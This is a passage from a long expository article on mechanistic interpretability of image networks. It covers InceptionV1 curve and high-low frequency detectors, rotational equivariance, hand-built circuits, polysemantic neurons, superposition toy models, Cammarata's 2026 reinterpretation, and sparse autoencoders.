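| Picture | Weighted sum | Activation |
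|---|---|---|
| Arch | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 | 5 |
| Left and middle of the arch only | 2 + 2 = 4 | 3 |
| Pointed roof (both sloping detectors half active at the peak) | 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 2 = 3 | 2 |
| Flat line all the way across | 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 | 1 |
| Rising line all the way across | 2 − 1 − 2 = −1 | 0 |
| Arch turned upside down | −2 + 2 − 2 = −2 | 0 |
| Dense texture with all three lines everywhere | 0 | 0 |

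The learned curve detectors also responded partially to corners and some straight lines in the researchers' tests. These weaker responses follow directly from the sum, so they need not indicate a second function.

If the negative weights were all zero, the texture in the last row would produce an activation of 5, the same as a perfect arch, and the upside-down arch would produce 1. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (*Maximally Tense Images*, 2024) examines images like this texture, which excite and inhibit a neuron at the same time and would wrongly activate it if it had no negative weights.

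Beyond the first layer, inhibition is also hard to guess from a neuron's preferred image. In the first layer, the patch that inhibits a neuron most is its filter with the signs reversed, and people in the 2024 study could learn to predict it from the image that excites the neuron most. They could not do so for later layers, so finding what suppresses a deeper neuron requires testing it or reading its weights.

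### Rotated copies

Reversing each row of the illustrative weights turns the arch detector into a detector for the same curve upside down. Similarly, InceptionV1's ten curve detectors are approximately rotated copies of one another, and the weights that build them rotate too.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, use the mathematical term for this symmetry. A function f is equivariant if

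```
f(g · x) = g · f(x)
```

Here x is an image, f(x) is the list of the ten curve detectors' activations at one point, and g is a rotation by a tenth of a full turn. Rotating the image and then recording the activations gives the same ten numbers as recording them first and then moving each number one place along the list. The corresponding rule for the weights is

```
W(a → b) = W(T(a) → T(b))
```

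where W(a → b) is the weight from an earlier neuron a to a later neuron b, and T rotates both neurons' preferred angles and their relative positions. A weight therefore depends on how the two neurons are placed relative to each other, whatever direction the pair as a whole is facing.

Symmetry reduces the number of weights a reader has to understand. Four early curve detectors spaced a quarter turn apart and four later ones with the same spacing form 16 pairs. Each pair has a five-by-five grid of weights, which makes 400 weights in total. If the symmetry were exact, pairs with the same angle between their two neurons would have the same grid, up to rotation. That angle can be 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so a reader would need to understand only four grids, or 100 weights, and could get the rest by rotation. For the whole curve circuit, which has around 50,000 weights, the reduction is by a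 factor of about 50.

Olah and colleagues compare this to reverse engineering a program and finding the same function copied into many places. Convolution already simplifies the analysis in the same way for position. Animal visual systems lack this simplification, and the researchers consider it one of their biggest advantages over neuroscientists.

The researchers also used the symmetry to predict what a new network would learn. They trained a network, loosely based on InceptionV1, in which half the neurons had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. If they had understood the original families correctly, similar families should appear in the new network. In the layer corresponding to 3b, they found curve detectors, boundary detectors and detectors for parted fur, among others. The network classified images very badly because they had not tried to tune it. Deciding that two families match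 also still takes human judgment, but the prediction could have failed, so its success is better evidence than another picture of a neuron already called a curve detector.

The symmetry in InceptionV1 is only approximate. Some families are missing rotated copies, and one member may have slightly different connections from the rest. The researchers also chose the four pairs of curve detectors in their example because their weights were unusually clean. Treating a family as identical copies could therefore hide how an individual neuron differs from the others.

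### A detector for changes in fine detail

Researchers expected to find curve detectors, so they might have read a familiar algorithm into ambiguous weights. That worry applies less to a family of 15 neurons in the fourth layer. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) reports that these neurons respond to fine detail on one side of their window and a smooth or blurred area on the other. One responds where a hummingbird's tiny head feathers meet an out-of-focus background, and also where a music player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen. A change in detail is therefore enough to activate it, even without an object boundary.

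Tests with drawn patterns confirmed that each neuron prefers the change in detail to run in a particular direction, and that the family covers every direction. The network could have produced this preference in at least two ways. The earlier neurons might already have responded to a change in detail in one direction, or the network might have given neurons with no preferred direction different weights at different positions.

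The weights support the second explanation. For one high-low frequency detector, most of the strongly connected third-layer neurons fell into two groups. One group excited the detector from the left and inhibited it from the right, and the other did the reverse. All the other high-low frequency detectors took input from the same two groups, with the positions of the weights rotated. Neurons in one group respond to fine textures, and neurons in the other respond to smooth ones.

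To check that the groups were real, the researchers used a technique called non-negative matrix factorization. It approximates a large table of weights with a few simple patterns. In this case, the weight from earlier neuron c at position p becomes

```
w(c, p) ≈ h(c) · u(p) + l(c) · v(p)
```

where h(c) and l(c) measure how far the neuron belongs to each group, and u(p) and v(p) give each group's weight at that position. When the researchers tested the two groups on drawn patterns, one responded to fine patterns and the other to coarse ones, almost regardless of angle. The position weights u and v were close to exact opposites.

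Suppose a detector has only two positions, and fine detail has a weight of 1 on the left and −1 on the right, while smoothness has the opposite weights. Detail on the left and smoothness on the right give 1 + 1, or 2. Detail on both sides gives 1 − 1, or 0, and so does smoothness on both sides. Smoothness on the left and detail on the right give −2, which the ReLU cuts to 0. The detector finds edges by comparing amounts of detail instead of brightness. The researchers noticed that each column of the real detector's weights follows roughly the same 1-2-1 pattern as the Sobel filter, which finds edges in brightness.

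Fifth-layer neurons use these detectors mainly to find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 neurons there with the largest weights from these detectors, eight help to detect boundaries. They usually respond to a change in detail whichever side is smoother, just as complex Gabors respond to an edge whichever side is brighter.

One third-layer neuron that detects contrasts between textures should have had a stripe of positive weights down the middle, but it contributed as if it were another detector of fine detail. The analysis also removed the ReLUs when it combined weights across more than one layer, which the researchers admit is not a good approximation. However, they found similar detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, about 30% of the way through each network. In AlexNet, a ResNet and InceptionV3, the weights split into the same two groups. This is stronger evidence than most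 claims about shared features have, because it compares how the neurons are built as well as what they respond to.

Entezari and Bair (2019), in *Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, had found similar neurons in AlexNet a few months before *Zoom In* described them. They were investigating monkey brain cells that respond more strongly to blurred shapes, and showed the network 2,534 pictures of simple shapes at seven levels of blur. Their strict test picked out only one neuron that responded to a boundary between blur and detail. When they looked at the photographs that most strongly activated each of the 256 neurons in the second layer, they judged that 36 (14%) mainly detected such boundaries. The two groups started from different questions and arrived at much the same feature, which makes it less likely that either had imagined it.

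### Curve detectors written by hand

An explanation based on reading weights can be convincing but wrong or incomplete. The most demanding check on the curve circuit was to rebuild it from the explanation alone. Olah wrote a small Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, ending in curve detectors. The program followed the rules the team had inferred, in which edges build lines, lines build small curves, and lines and small curves build larger ones. He did not copy InceptionV1's weights or train the new network.

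Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, compared the two sets of curve detectors by showing them drawn curves. They report that the hand-built neurons "approximate the natural ones" over a range of sizes and angles. *Zoom In* had similarly said that the handwritten weights "significantly mimic" the original detectors. Neither phrase specifies how large an error would count as failure. The comparison measured the neurons' responses to drawings, not how accurately InceptionV1 would classify photographs with the hand-built detectors in place of its own.

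The hand-built network reproduced how InceptionV1 assembles a curve from its parts, but not everything InceptionV1 does to recognise those parts on fur, metal or patterned cloth. InceptionV1's curve detectors respond to curves in almost any colour or texture, and the hand-built ones do not handle that variety. This omission is serious because the main difficulty is detecting curves in ordinary photographs, which Cammarata and colleagues call an arguably unsolved problem for older, hand-designed computer vision.

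Many different sets of weights could detect drawn curves, so a working hand-built network shows that the proposed algorithm is sufficient, but not that InceptionV1 uses it. The evidence for that is in InceptionV1's learned weights, which contain the proposed pattern, in which matching pieces along the curve excite the neuron and opposing ones inhibit it.

This is still much more than recordings or ablation could have provided, and it is close to the synthetic replacement that Jonas and Kording discussed. In the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah called being able to write weights by hand "a very high standard for understanding systems". The team came close to meeting that standard for the way InceptionV1 assembles simple curves.

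### The price of a careful explanation

Studying ten curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 took months, and the network has about 10,000 neurons. At that rate, nobody would finish studying even this small network. Cammarata and colleagues acknowledge in *Curve Detectors* that this may seem worrying if the goal is to reverse engineer whole networks, but they reply that the basics are usually easy to work out. They say they understood the main function of the curve detectors at first glance and spent the remaining time on details, new techniques and doubts that others might raise.

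That reply is only partly convincing. Researchers' first impression of the curve detectors was right, but they know this because of the months of work that followed. Zimmermann and colleagues found that people who had seen a neuron's preferred images did far worse at predicting its responses to less extreme photographs. A quick look may be enough to name a neuron correctly but not to explain it, and the explanation of any neuron in a later layer depends on the earlier names being right.

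Software might reduce the labour. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) presents an automatic method that starts from a single image and traces groups of connected neurons through networks such as ResNet-50. The method measures how sensitive one neuron is to another, and it found 20 separate circuits for one example image. A person still has to work out what each circuit computes, which was the slow part of the work on curves.

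Olah and colleagues found no sign of a second algorithm in the curve circuit, but they said that it contained many smaller weights whose role they did not understand. A curve detector in the fifth layer has 6,400 weights if it has a five-by-five grid for each of the 256 neurons in the fourth layer. Suppose that 25 of those weights are 1, the other 6,375 have a size of 0.01, and every input is 1. If the small weights were all positive, they would add about 64 to the total, more than twice as much as the large ones. If their signs were random, they would typically add or subtract about 0.8, which hardly matters. So whether it is safe to ignore small weights depends on how they combine as well as on their individual sizes.

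Evidence from another network suggests that most connections can be left out. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* describes a method that removes the connections contributing least to one of AlexNet's 1,000 output categories. Keeping a median of 5% of the connections preserved 85% of the original score on a measure of how well the reduced circuit could replace the full one. This makes a short explanation more plausible, but the other 95% accounted for some of the performance. Ranking connections by their contribution is also a more careful way to discard them than looking only at the largest weights.

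The displayed weights are also simplified in another way. Between the fourth layer and a curve detector, InceptionV1 reduces the 256 channels to a much smaller number, applies a ReLU and then uses a five-by-five filter. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets of weights together and left out the ReLU. Suppose an intermediate neuron subtracts input B from input A and passes the result on with a weight of 1. According to the multiplied weights, B always inhibits the curve detector. But if A is 0 and B is 1, the ReLU changes the intermediate result from −1 to 0, and B has no effect. The hand-built network gives some reassurance that the general account holds despite such approximations.

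### One network and its early layers

Nearly all this detailed work concerns InceptionV1. *Zoom In* also reported curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG-19 and a ResNet, but described the evidence that networks share features and circuits as anecdotal. In a later talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that curve detectors exist in more or less every vision model the team had examined. Finding curve detectors in other networks doesn't show that those networks build them in the same way, and the published evidence on how they are built comes mostly from InceptionV1.

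The method has also been used on neurons in somewhat deeper layers than the curve detectors. *Zoom In* traces a circuit across four layers in which one pathway detects dogs' heads facing left and a mirrored pathway detects heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other, and later neurons combine them to detect a head facing either way. Olah's slides report a test of a related neuron, which responds to a head and neck facing right. Removing it caused the network to misclassify animals facing right. A correct reading of the weights should predict this kind of specific error, but the test checks only one consequence of the explanation and does not rebuild the circuit.

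Critics could still object that Olah's team decided for itself when an explanation was good enough. *Zoom In* answers that claims about circuits are falsifiable because they imply what a change to the weights will do, which can be worked out mathematically for a very small circuit. But Olah and colleagues accept that each claim covers very little of the network's behaviour. They hoped that statements about a whole model could eventually be broken down into statements about circuits, but nobody had done this for InceptionV1. In his slides, Olah presented explaining a single network in full as an open challenge, and asked how anyone would define success.

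The first five layers contain only about a tenth of InceptionV1's neurons, and the account of those layers is also incomplete. Many neurons in the fifth layer have no simple description because they respond to certain parts of animals' bodies and to many other things. A neuron deeper in the network responds to both cats and cars. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (*Missing Curve Detectors*, 2024) later found that at least some of the early neurons that had seemed uninterpretable combine with others to represent clear features, which an inventory of single neurons could not have shown.

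## Neurons that respond to unrelated things

To read a network's weights, researchers need to know what each neuron responds to, but many neurons in InceptionV1's later layers seemed to respond to several different things. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that look unrelated. The best-known example is neuron 55 in layer 4e, five layers after the curve detectors. Olah and colleagues found that it responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. They rejected the idea that the three share some subtle property, because the synthesized images contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

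A neuron can respond to very different pictures without being polysemantic. For example, one InceptionV1 neuron responds to dogs' heads facing either left or right, which are two views of the same thing. Nobody had found a similar link between the cats and cars that activate another neuron.

Polysemantic neurons make weights ambiguous. Suppose that a cat-and-car neuron has a weight of 2 to a later neuron that responds to both kittens and lorries. The weight might help the later neuron detect kittens, lorries, or both, and researchers can't tell which from the number alone. If each neuron has five meanings, one weight covers 5 × 5 = 25 possible relationships, which they can't consider separately. Olah and colleagues hoped either to "unfold" such a network into one whose features each have a single meaning, or to train networks without polysemantic neurons.

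### A car feature among the dog detectors

*Zoom In* also proposed a reason for the mixing, based on a circuit in the middle of the network. A neuron in layer 4c detects cars by responding to windows at the top of its field and wheels at the bottom. Its strongest connections to the next layer seemed to lead to several neurons that mainly detected dogs, rather than to another car detector, as might have been expected.

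The network had already separated cars from dogs in layer 4c, so Olah and colleagues reasoned that difficulty telling them apart did not explain the mixing. They suggested that training had mixed the two because this uses fewer neurons, and they called the phenomenon superposition. A later layer can still tell them apart as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

A made-up example shows how a later layer could do this. Neurons A, B and C each detect one breed of dog, with an activation of 1 when that breed is present, and a car activates both A and B. A later neuron then computes

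```
ReLU(A + B − 1)
```

A car gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and a single dog of any breed gives 0. The later neuron therefore detects cars, although no neuron in the previous layer responds only to cars. It also wrongly gives 1 when dogs of the first two breeds appear together.

Three neurons form only three such pairs, but 100 neurons form 4,950. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but for exponentially many that are nearly at right angles. A layer could therefore store many more features than it has neurons, as long as few are present at once. The InceptionV1 circuit would be an example only if some later neuron recovered the car from the combination, as the sum above does.

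### The smallest case of superposition

Olah later worked at Anthropic with a team that tested whether training can produce superposition at all. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to compress a list of features and then restore it. The list **x** has n numbers, the compressed list **h** has only m, and the restored list **x′** has n again:

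```
h  = W x
x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ W x + b)
```

W is a table of weights with one column for each feature, and that column is the feature's direction in the compressed space. Wᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged, and b is a list of constants. Training adjusts W and b to reduce the loss

```
L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²
```

which adds up the squared errors over all inputs and features, each multiplied by the feature's importance Iᵢ. The researchers generated the inputs themselves. Each feature is 0 with probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

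The smallest case has two features and one number to store them in. With W = (1, −1) and b = 0, the stored number is h = x₁ − x₂, and the model reconstructs the features as ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

| Features (x₁, x₂) | Stored number h | Restored features |
|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) |
| (0, 0.6) | −0.6 | (0, 0.6) |
| (0.7, 0.7) | 0 | (0, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0) |

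The model restores either feature perfectly when it occurs alone, but two equal features cancel to zero. The ReLU is essential because without it, the output for the first row would be (0.8, −0.8), with an error in the second feature even though only the first was present.

The benefit of this arrangement depends on how often both features are present. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is present, and suppose the two features occur independently and are equally important, with I = 1. When both are present, the model's output for each is too low by the smaller feature's value, which makes the average loss p²/3. The model could instead store only the first feature, with W = (1, 0), and always output the average value of the second, which would make the average loss p/3 − p²/4.

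| How often each feature is present | Loss if the two share one number | Loss if the model stores only one |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.333 | 0.083 |
| Half the time | 0.083 | 0.104 |
| One time in 10 | 0.0033 | 0.031 |
| One time in 100 | 0.00003 | 0.0033 |

Sharing is better whenever each feature is present less than four sevenths of the time, and much better when the features are rare. This is because a model that ignores a feature makes an error every time that feature appears, while a model that shares makes an error only when both features appear together.

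Elhage and colleagues saw the same change in trained models with 20 features and five stored numbers. A version without the ReLU always kept the five most important features. The ReLU version did the same when every feature was always present. As the features became sparser, the ReLU version began to store extra ones, starting with the less important. At first it arranged them in opposite pairs, like the 1 and −1 above, and then in more complicated patterns. Models with 80 features and 20 stored numbers behaved similarly.

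The constants in b help remove small errors. Suppose five features have directions of length 1, spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle. A feature with a value of 1 produces a false reading of about 0.31 in each of its two neighbours. Setting every constant to −0.31 cuts those false readings to zero but also lowers the true reading from 1 to 0.69.

### What the toy model can and cannot show

The toy model shows that ordinary training can produce superposition. Researchers studying InceptionV1 have to judge what its features are, but Elhage and colleagues chose the toy model's features themselves, so they could check exactly which ones it stored and how much those features overlapped. They also found that small models can calculate with features in superposition, at least for a function as simple as the absolute value. They therefore suggested that real networks approximately simulate much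 larger networks in which each feature has its own neuron.

The result doesn't show that InceptionV1 uses superposition, and Elhage and colleagues say it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". One reason for doubt is that the toy model is trained to restore every feature separately. An image classifier only has to give the right category, so it can merge two features when the difference doesn't affect the category. In the smallest case, merging would mean W = (1, 1), and the model would turn an input of (0.8, 0) into (0.8, 0.8). The toy loss penalises that error heavily, but the same merger might be harmless in a classifier if the two features were saloon cars and estate cars.

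The toy model's stored numbers also differ from neurons because they don't pass through a ReLU. Replacing W with RW, for any rotation R, rotates **h** but leaves the output unchanged, because (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀW, so the individual numbers in **h** need not mean anything. InceptionV1's neurons do have a ReLU, which would set the negative half of an opposite pair to zero, so neuron 55 has to respond to cats and cars with activations of the same sign. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, similarly expects language models to use this kind of compression in the running vector that passes between layers, but not in their neurons.

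Polysemanticity is an observation about what a neuron responds to, while superposition is one possible explanation of it. A network can have polysemantic neurons even when it has as many neurons as features. Suppose that x and y are two unrelated features between 0 and 1, and that two neurons compute

```
A = x + y
B = x − y + 1
```

Both neurons respond to both features, so each looks polysemantic. But a later neuron can recover x exactly as (A + B − 1)/2 and y as (A − B + 1)/2, with no interference even when both are present. The features here are just not aligned with individual neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that a second network could split some polysemantic neurons into more specific features, which is consistent with both this explanation and superposition.

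Third, the neuron may detect a single property that people have failed to notice. Someone who had never heard of symmetry might think a symmetry detector responded to an arbitrary list of butterflies, faces and vases. Olah and colleagues considered and dismissed this explanation for neuron 55, but one of them has since changed his mind.

### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that he and his colleagues misread both of their main examples. He presents the essay as an informal "working hypothesis". Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In* and led the work on curve detectors at OpenAI. He now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and research.

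He now reads neuron 55 as detecting a sharp V shape that opens outwards. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了* (2026), a Chinese report on the essay, lists foxes' faces and rising flames or jets of water among the things that also excite the neuron. Rounded shapes inhibit it. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, from the Chinese technology site 雷峰网 (Leiphone), gives balls, round faces and wheels as examples.

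Cammarata blames the original mistake largely on feature visualization. As 雷峰网 describes the argument, ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that a search for the image that most activates a neuron tends to add whiskers and fur, whatever the neuron detects. His team adjusted the penalties to keep the search closer to the activations that real photographs produce, and examined the images that inhibit the neuron most. The suspicion is reasonable, because Geirhos and colleagues had found that synthesized images produce quite unnatural activity in much of InceptionV1, and *Zoom In* had relied on the whiskers and fur when it ruled out a shared property.

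The V shape accounts for images that "cats and cars" does not cover, such as flames, and for what inhibits the neuron. However, this explanation also rests on interpreting pictures, and the person who proposed it once drew the opposite conclusion from pictures of the same neuron. Drawings would test it more strictly, as they did for the curve detectors. If it is right, a plain V without fur or metal should excite the neuron, and the response should fall as the point of the V becomes rounder. A cat's face with a rounded outline should excite the neuron much less than a pointed one. The explanation also has to account for the cats' legs that *Zoom In* listed.

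Cammarata's objection to the car circuit matters more for superposition, because the name came from that circuit. He writes that he and Olah found it in 2019, and that he never saw another and knows of no published second example with the right structure. He also argues that no later neuron recovers the car from the combination of dog neurons. In the made-up example, that would mean finding A, B and C but no neuron that computes ReLU(A + B − 1).

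According to 雷峰网, he thinks the supposed dog neurons respond to any symmetrical object that faces the viewer. AI agents traced the circuit's connections and ablated parts of it, and the results suggested this. Dogs in photographs often face the viewer, and so do some cars. Later car and dog circuits both use the neurons' output as evidence about which way an object is facing.

Failing to find a neuron that recovers the car is weaker evidence than finding one would have been. Many later neurons could each use a little of the combination through small weights, which were the part of InceptionV1 that Olah's team understood least. If Cammarata is right, the original example of superposition in a trained network no longer counts as one. The toy model would be unaffected because it doesn't depend on InceptionV1, and DeepTech深科技 cautions that the hypothesis has other theoretical and experimental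 support.

### Neurons that grow branches

Some neurons respond to things that share no single property, not even a V shape. Cammarata explains most of these by what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that detects one thing begins to respond to something related, then to something related to that. The first and last things look unrelated to anyone who doesn't know the steps between them. His clearest example comes from a language model, where a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

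雷峰网 retells an example from vision with more steps, in which the responses of a neuron for yellow rapeseed flowers branch out to other yellow things, to round things, and to dogs in rapeseed fields. The neuron eventually responds to broccoli too.

Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about which features share a neuron. Under superposition, a network can put two features on the same neuron because they rarely interfere, and many other pairings would have worked almost as well, so knowing that a neuron responds to cats would barely help predict what else it responds to. Under recursive generalization, the features should be related, and copies of the network saved earlier in training should show the neuron spreading from one feature to the next. Cammarata says he has watched neurons grow this way and has found the same pattern everywhere he has looked.

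This explanation may be too easy to apply. A person who can use colour, shape, setting and meaning as links could probably connect almost any two objects in a few steps. A chain of such links is therefore evidence only if the intermediate things also activate the neuron, and if the chains for real neurons are shorter or more convincing than those for random pairs. Training the same design several times from different random weights would also help test the explanation. If cats shared a neuron with fire engines in one run and with teapots in the next, it would seem more likely that unrelated features are packed into the same neuron arbitrarily.

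Cammarata also tried to force the network into superposition. He cut layer 3b, which contains the curve detectors, from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained InceptionV1 from scratch. Information can't bypass this layer, so if a shortage of neurons leads to arbitrary mixing, the ten neurons should have responded to unrelated things. Instead, according to 雷峰网, all ten were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing the ten detectors for curves at particular angles, and two others replaced the various detectors for round shapes.

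This result is a problem for the simplest account of superposition, in which any shortage of neurons makes a network mix unrelated things. It fits the earlier point about the loss, since a classifier can stop distinguishing the angles of curves if it can classify images without them. But the layer was a mild test in one respect, because sharing neurons is most useful for rare features, and curves are far more common in photographs than, say, one kind of car.

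### InceptionV1 retrained

InceptionV1 was hardest to interpret in its later layers, where rarer features appear. Cammarata recalls that almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He attributes this to flaws in the 2014 design, which made it difficult for deep layers to learn well, and to weak tools, which made the neurons look messier. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are easily interpretable after what he calls ordinary architectural improvements, with the same training data and model size.

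DeepTech深科技 identifies the improved network as ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional design with residual connections. A layer with a residual connection adds its result to its input, so information can pass through the network without every layer having to preserve it. Olah and colleagues had already suspected that InceptionV1's early layers trained poorly, and the new result suggests that its late layers may have too. But ConvNeXt differs from InceptionV1 in several ways, so comparing the two can't show which change made the neurons clearer.

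Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. A neuron in a smaller version might respond to many kinds of car, while the larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. Under superposition, one would expect more unrelated mixtures in the smaller networks, but he reports broader categories instead. He also retrained the original design, and it still produced messy deep layers. He followed the least readable neurons he could find and saw that they had spread into related things.

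Part of this disagreement is about the word "feature". Elhage and colleagues found it hard to define, but had in mind something that a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron to. By that definition, a small network's single car neuron combines several features, since a larger network has a neuron for each kind of car. Cammarata would say the neuron responds to one general feature. Both descriptions agree about the neuron's activations, so experiments can't decide between them, but experiments can settle whether networks also combine things as unlike as cars and dogs.

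The figure of 99 to 100% needs more caution than the general trend, because Cammarata himself judged what counts as interpretable. He says that a similar score for language models depends on how strong an activation must be to count and on what one regards as "one thing", and that such scores are only a rough guide. Interpretable neurons are also easier to find in the last layer, which comes just before the network assigns a category, so a neuron that responds to one breed of dog is both useful there and easy to name. That can't explain the whole improvement, since InceptionV1's last layer had the same advantage and scored badly.

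Zimmermann and colleagues used other people as judges and got less encouraging results, with newer networks no easier to interpret than InceptionV1. Their tests sampled neurons more widely and did not use Cammarata's improved pictures, so they don't directly contradict him. The obvious next step would be to run the same kind of test on his retrained networks, with participants who don't know which network each neuron came from.

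His employer, Goodfire, also has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But Cammarata is retracting claims that helped establish his reputation, which is some evidence of good faith. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) also reports him saying that some people have taken his conclusions too far and that the importance of combinations of neurons remains an open question.

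The day after the essay appeared, DeepTech深科技 noted that nobody had independently reproduced its results. The technical papers and replies that followed in November 2026 were mostly about language models, so they don't replace a second team's examination of the vision networks. They include Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), and *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which disputes how far the companion paper's findings extend. The closest to a response from Anthropic, where the toy model was developed, is *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), written during a fellowship there. It also finds that neurons in language models rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once.

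Even a perfect score for readable neurons would mean only that researchers had located the features, not that they had explained them. Cammarata calls his retrained model "the first non-trivial neural network I feel I mostly understand". A clear name for every neuron would remove the ambiguity that made deeper weights so hard to read, but someone would still have to read them. If neuron 55 detects a V, for example, its weights should be positive for lines leaning left on the left side of its field and for lines leaning right on the right side, and negative for round shapes. A person who found that pattern could build a copy of the neuron by setting the weights by hand, and test whether it responds to foxes, flames and the fronts of cars.

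## Features extracted by a second model, and tests on random networks

If a network spreads some of its features over several neurons, researchers can't find those features by labeling neurons one at a time. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. Each feature is a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of neurons. If every direction has a single meaning, the connections between directions should be easier to interpret than those between neurons with several meanings.

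### How a sparse autoencoder works

The autoencoder takes the activations at one place in the network as a list of numbers **x**. An encoder turns them into a longer list **z**, with one number for each feature, and a decoder turns **z** back into an approximation of the original activations:

```
z  = ReLU(E x + c)
x′ = D z + b
```

E and D are tables of weights, and c and b are lists of constants. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts all four to reduce the loss

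```
L = Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ
```

The first part measures how badly the decoder reproduces the activations. The second part penalises the use of features, and λ sets how heavily. The loss adds up the features' values instead of counting the active features because, as Barez and colleagues explain, a small change in a value rarely changes the count, so a count would give training almost no gradient. The autoencoder could also lower the penalty without using fewer features, by making every value in **z** tiny and every column of D very long, so designers usually fix the length of each column at 1.

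The made-up layer from the discussion of superposition shows why this might undo mixing. Neurons A, B and C each detect one breed of dog, and a car activates both A and B. Suppose the autoencoder has a feature for each breed and a fourth feature whose direction lies halfway between A and B. A car produces the activations (1, 1, 0), and two descriptions reproduce them exactly:

| Description | Values in z | Penalty (with λ = 0.1) |
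|---|---|---|
| First breed and second breed | 1 and 1 | 0.2 |
| Car | 1.41 | 0.141 |

The penalty favours the single car feature. Like superposition itself, the method works only if the first two breeds rarely appear together.

If the superposition hypothesis is true, there is good reason to expect autoencoders to work. When signals are combinations of a few items from a long list, and the items don't point in very similar directions, methods of this kind can recover the list. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, confirmed this on artificial data made by mixing 512 known features into 256 numbers. Autoencoders with enough features recovered them almost perfectly, provided λ was neither too small nor too large. Nobody has the true list for a real network, so researchers have to judge an autoencoder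 by how well it reproduces the activations and whether people can understand its features.

Many newer autoencoders drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values in **z**, setting the rest to zero. The penalty reduces the values even of features that are clearly present, and this method avoids that.

### Curves at the missing angles

For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the network's first five layers, with two to eight times as many features as neurons. Most positions in a photograph show background and produce weak activations, so Gorton sampled strong activations more often.

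In the fifth layer, some features closely matched the known curve-detecting neurons. Others responded to curves at angles that none of those neurons detect. Gorton checked both kinds with drawn curves, as Olah's team had done, and the new tuning curves covered several of the angles the neurons had missed.

The autoencoder also split neuron 359, which responds to curves at two very different angles, mainly into a left-curve feature, a right-curve feature and a leftover feature that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the leftover was a flaw in the autoencoder and trained two more with larger penalties. As the penalty λ increased, the leftover's strongest activation fell and those of the two single-curve features rose. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also shows that the list of features depends partly on a setting the researcher chooses.

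The autoencoder split other neurons in similar ways. One that preferred boundaries with fur on one side became a general boundary feature and a separate fur feature. Olah's team could not classify one second-layer neuron, which the autoencoder split into features for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and complex Gabors. Gorton presents these as examples from an early report and does not estimate how often such splits succeed.

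From the fourth layer onwards, InceptionV1 applies filters of several sizes in parallel branches and joins their outputs. Gorton trained each autoencoder for the fourth and fifth layers on a single branch, then found that many features are spread across branches, so this approach probably missed some. Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on whole layers instead and studied the five layers after the curve detectors.

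In four of those five layers, the branch with five-by-five filters tended to detect animals. Its features covered poses and positions in the earlier layers, and particular species in the later ones. In one layer, colour features were concentrated in the branch with one-by-one filters, perhaps because detecting a colour doesn't require comparing neighbouring positions. Bozoukov also traced a chain in which features for animals facing left and right feed a feature for animals' faces, which feeds features for fluffy white fur and dogs' legs. To trace these connections, Bozoukov removed the activations most closely related to a feature and looked for the largest change in the next layer.

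Both studies mainly locate features. The chain shows that one feature depends on another, but not what calculation connects them. In principle, a reader could work out that calculation from the network's weights because, if one ignores the ReLUs, the weight between two directions is a combination of the weights between their neurons. Neither study went as far as rebuilding a feature by hand.

### Features in vision transformers

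A vision transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each patch of an image. Each layer has attention heads, which move information between patches, and a feed-forward (MLP) block, which processes each patch separately. Both add their results to the numbers in the residual stream.

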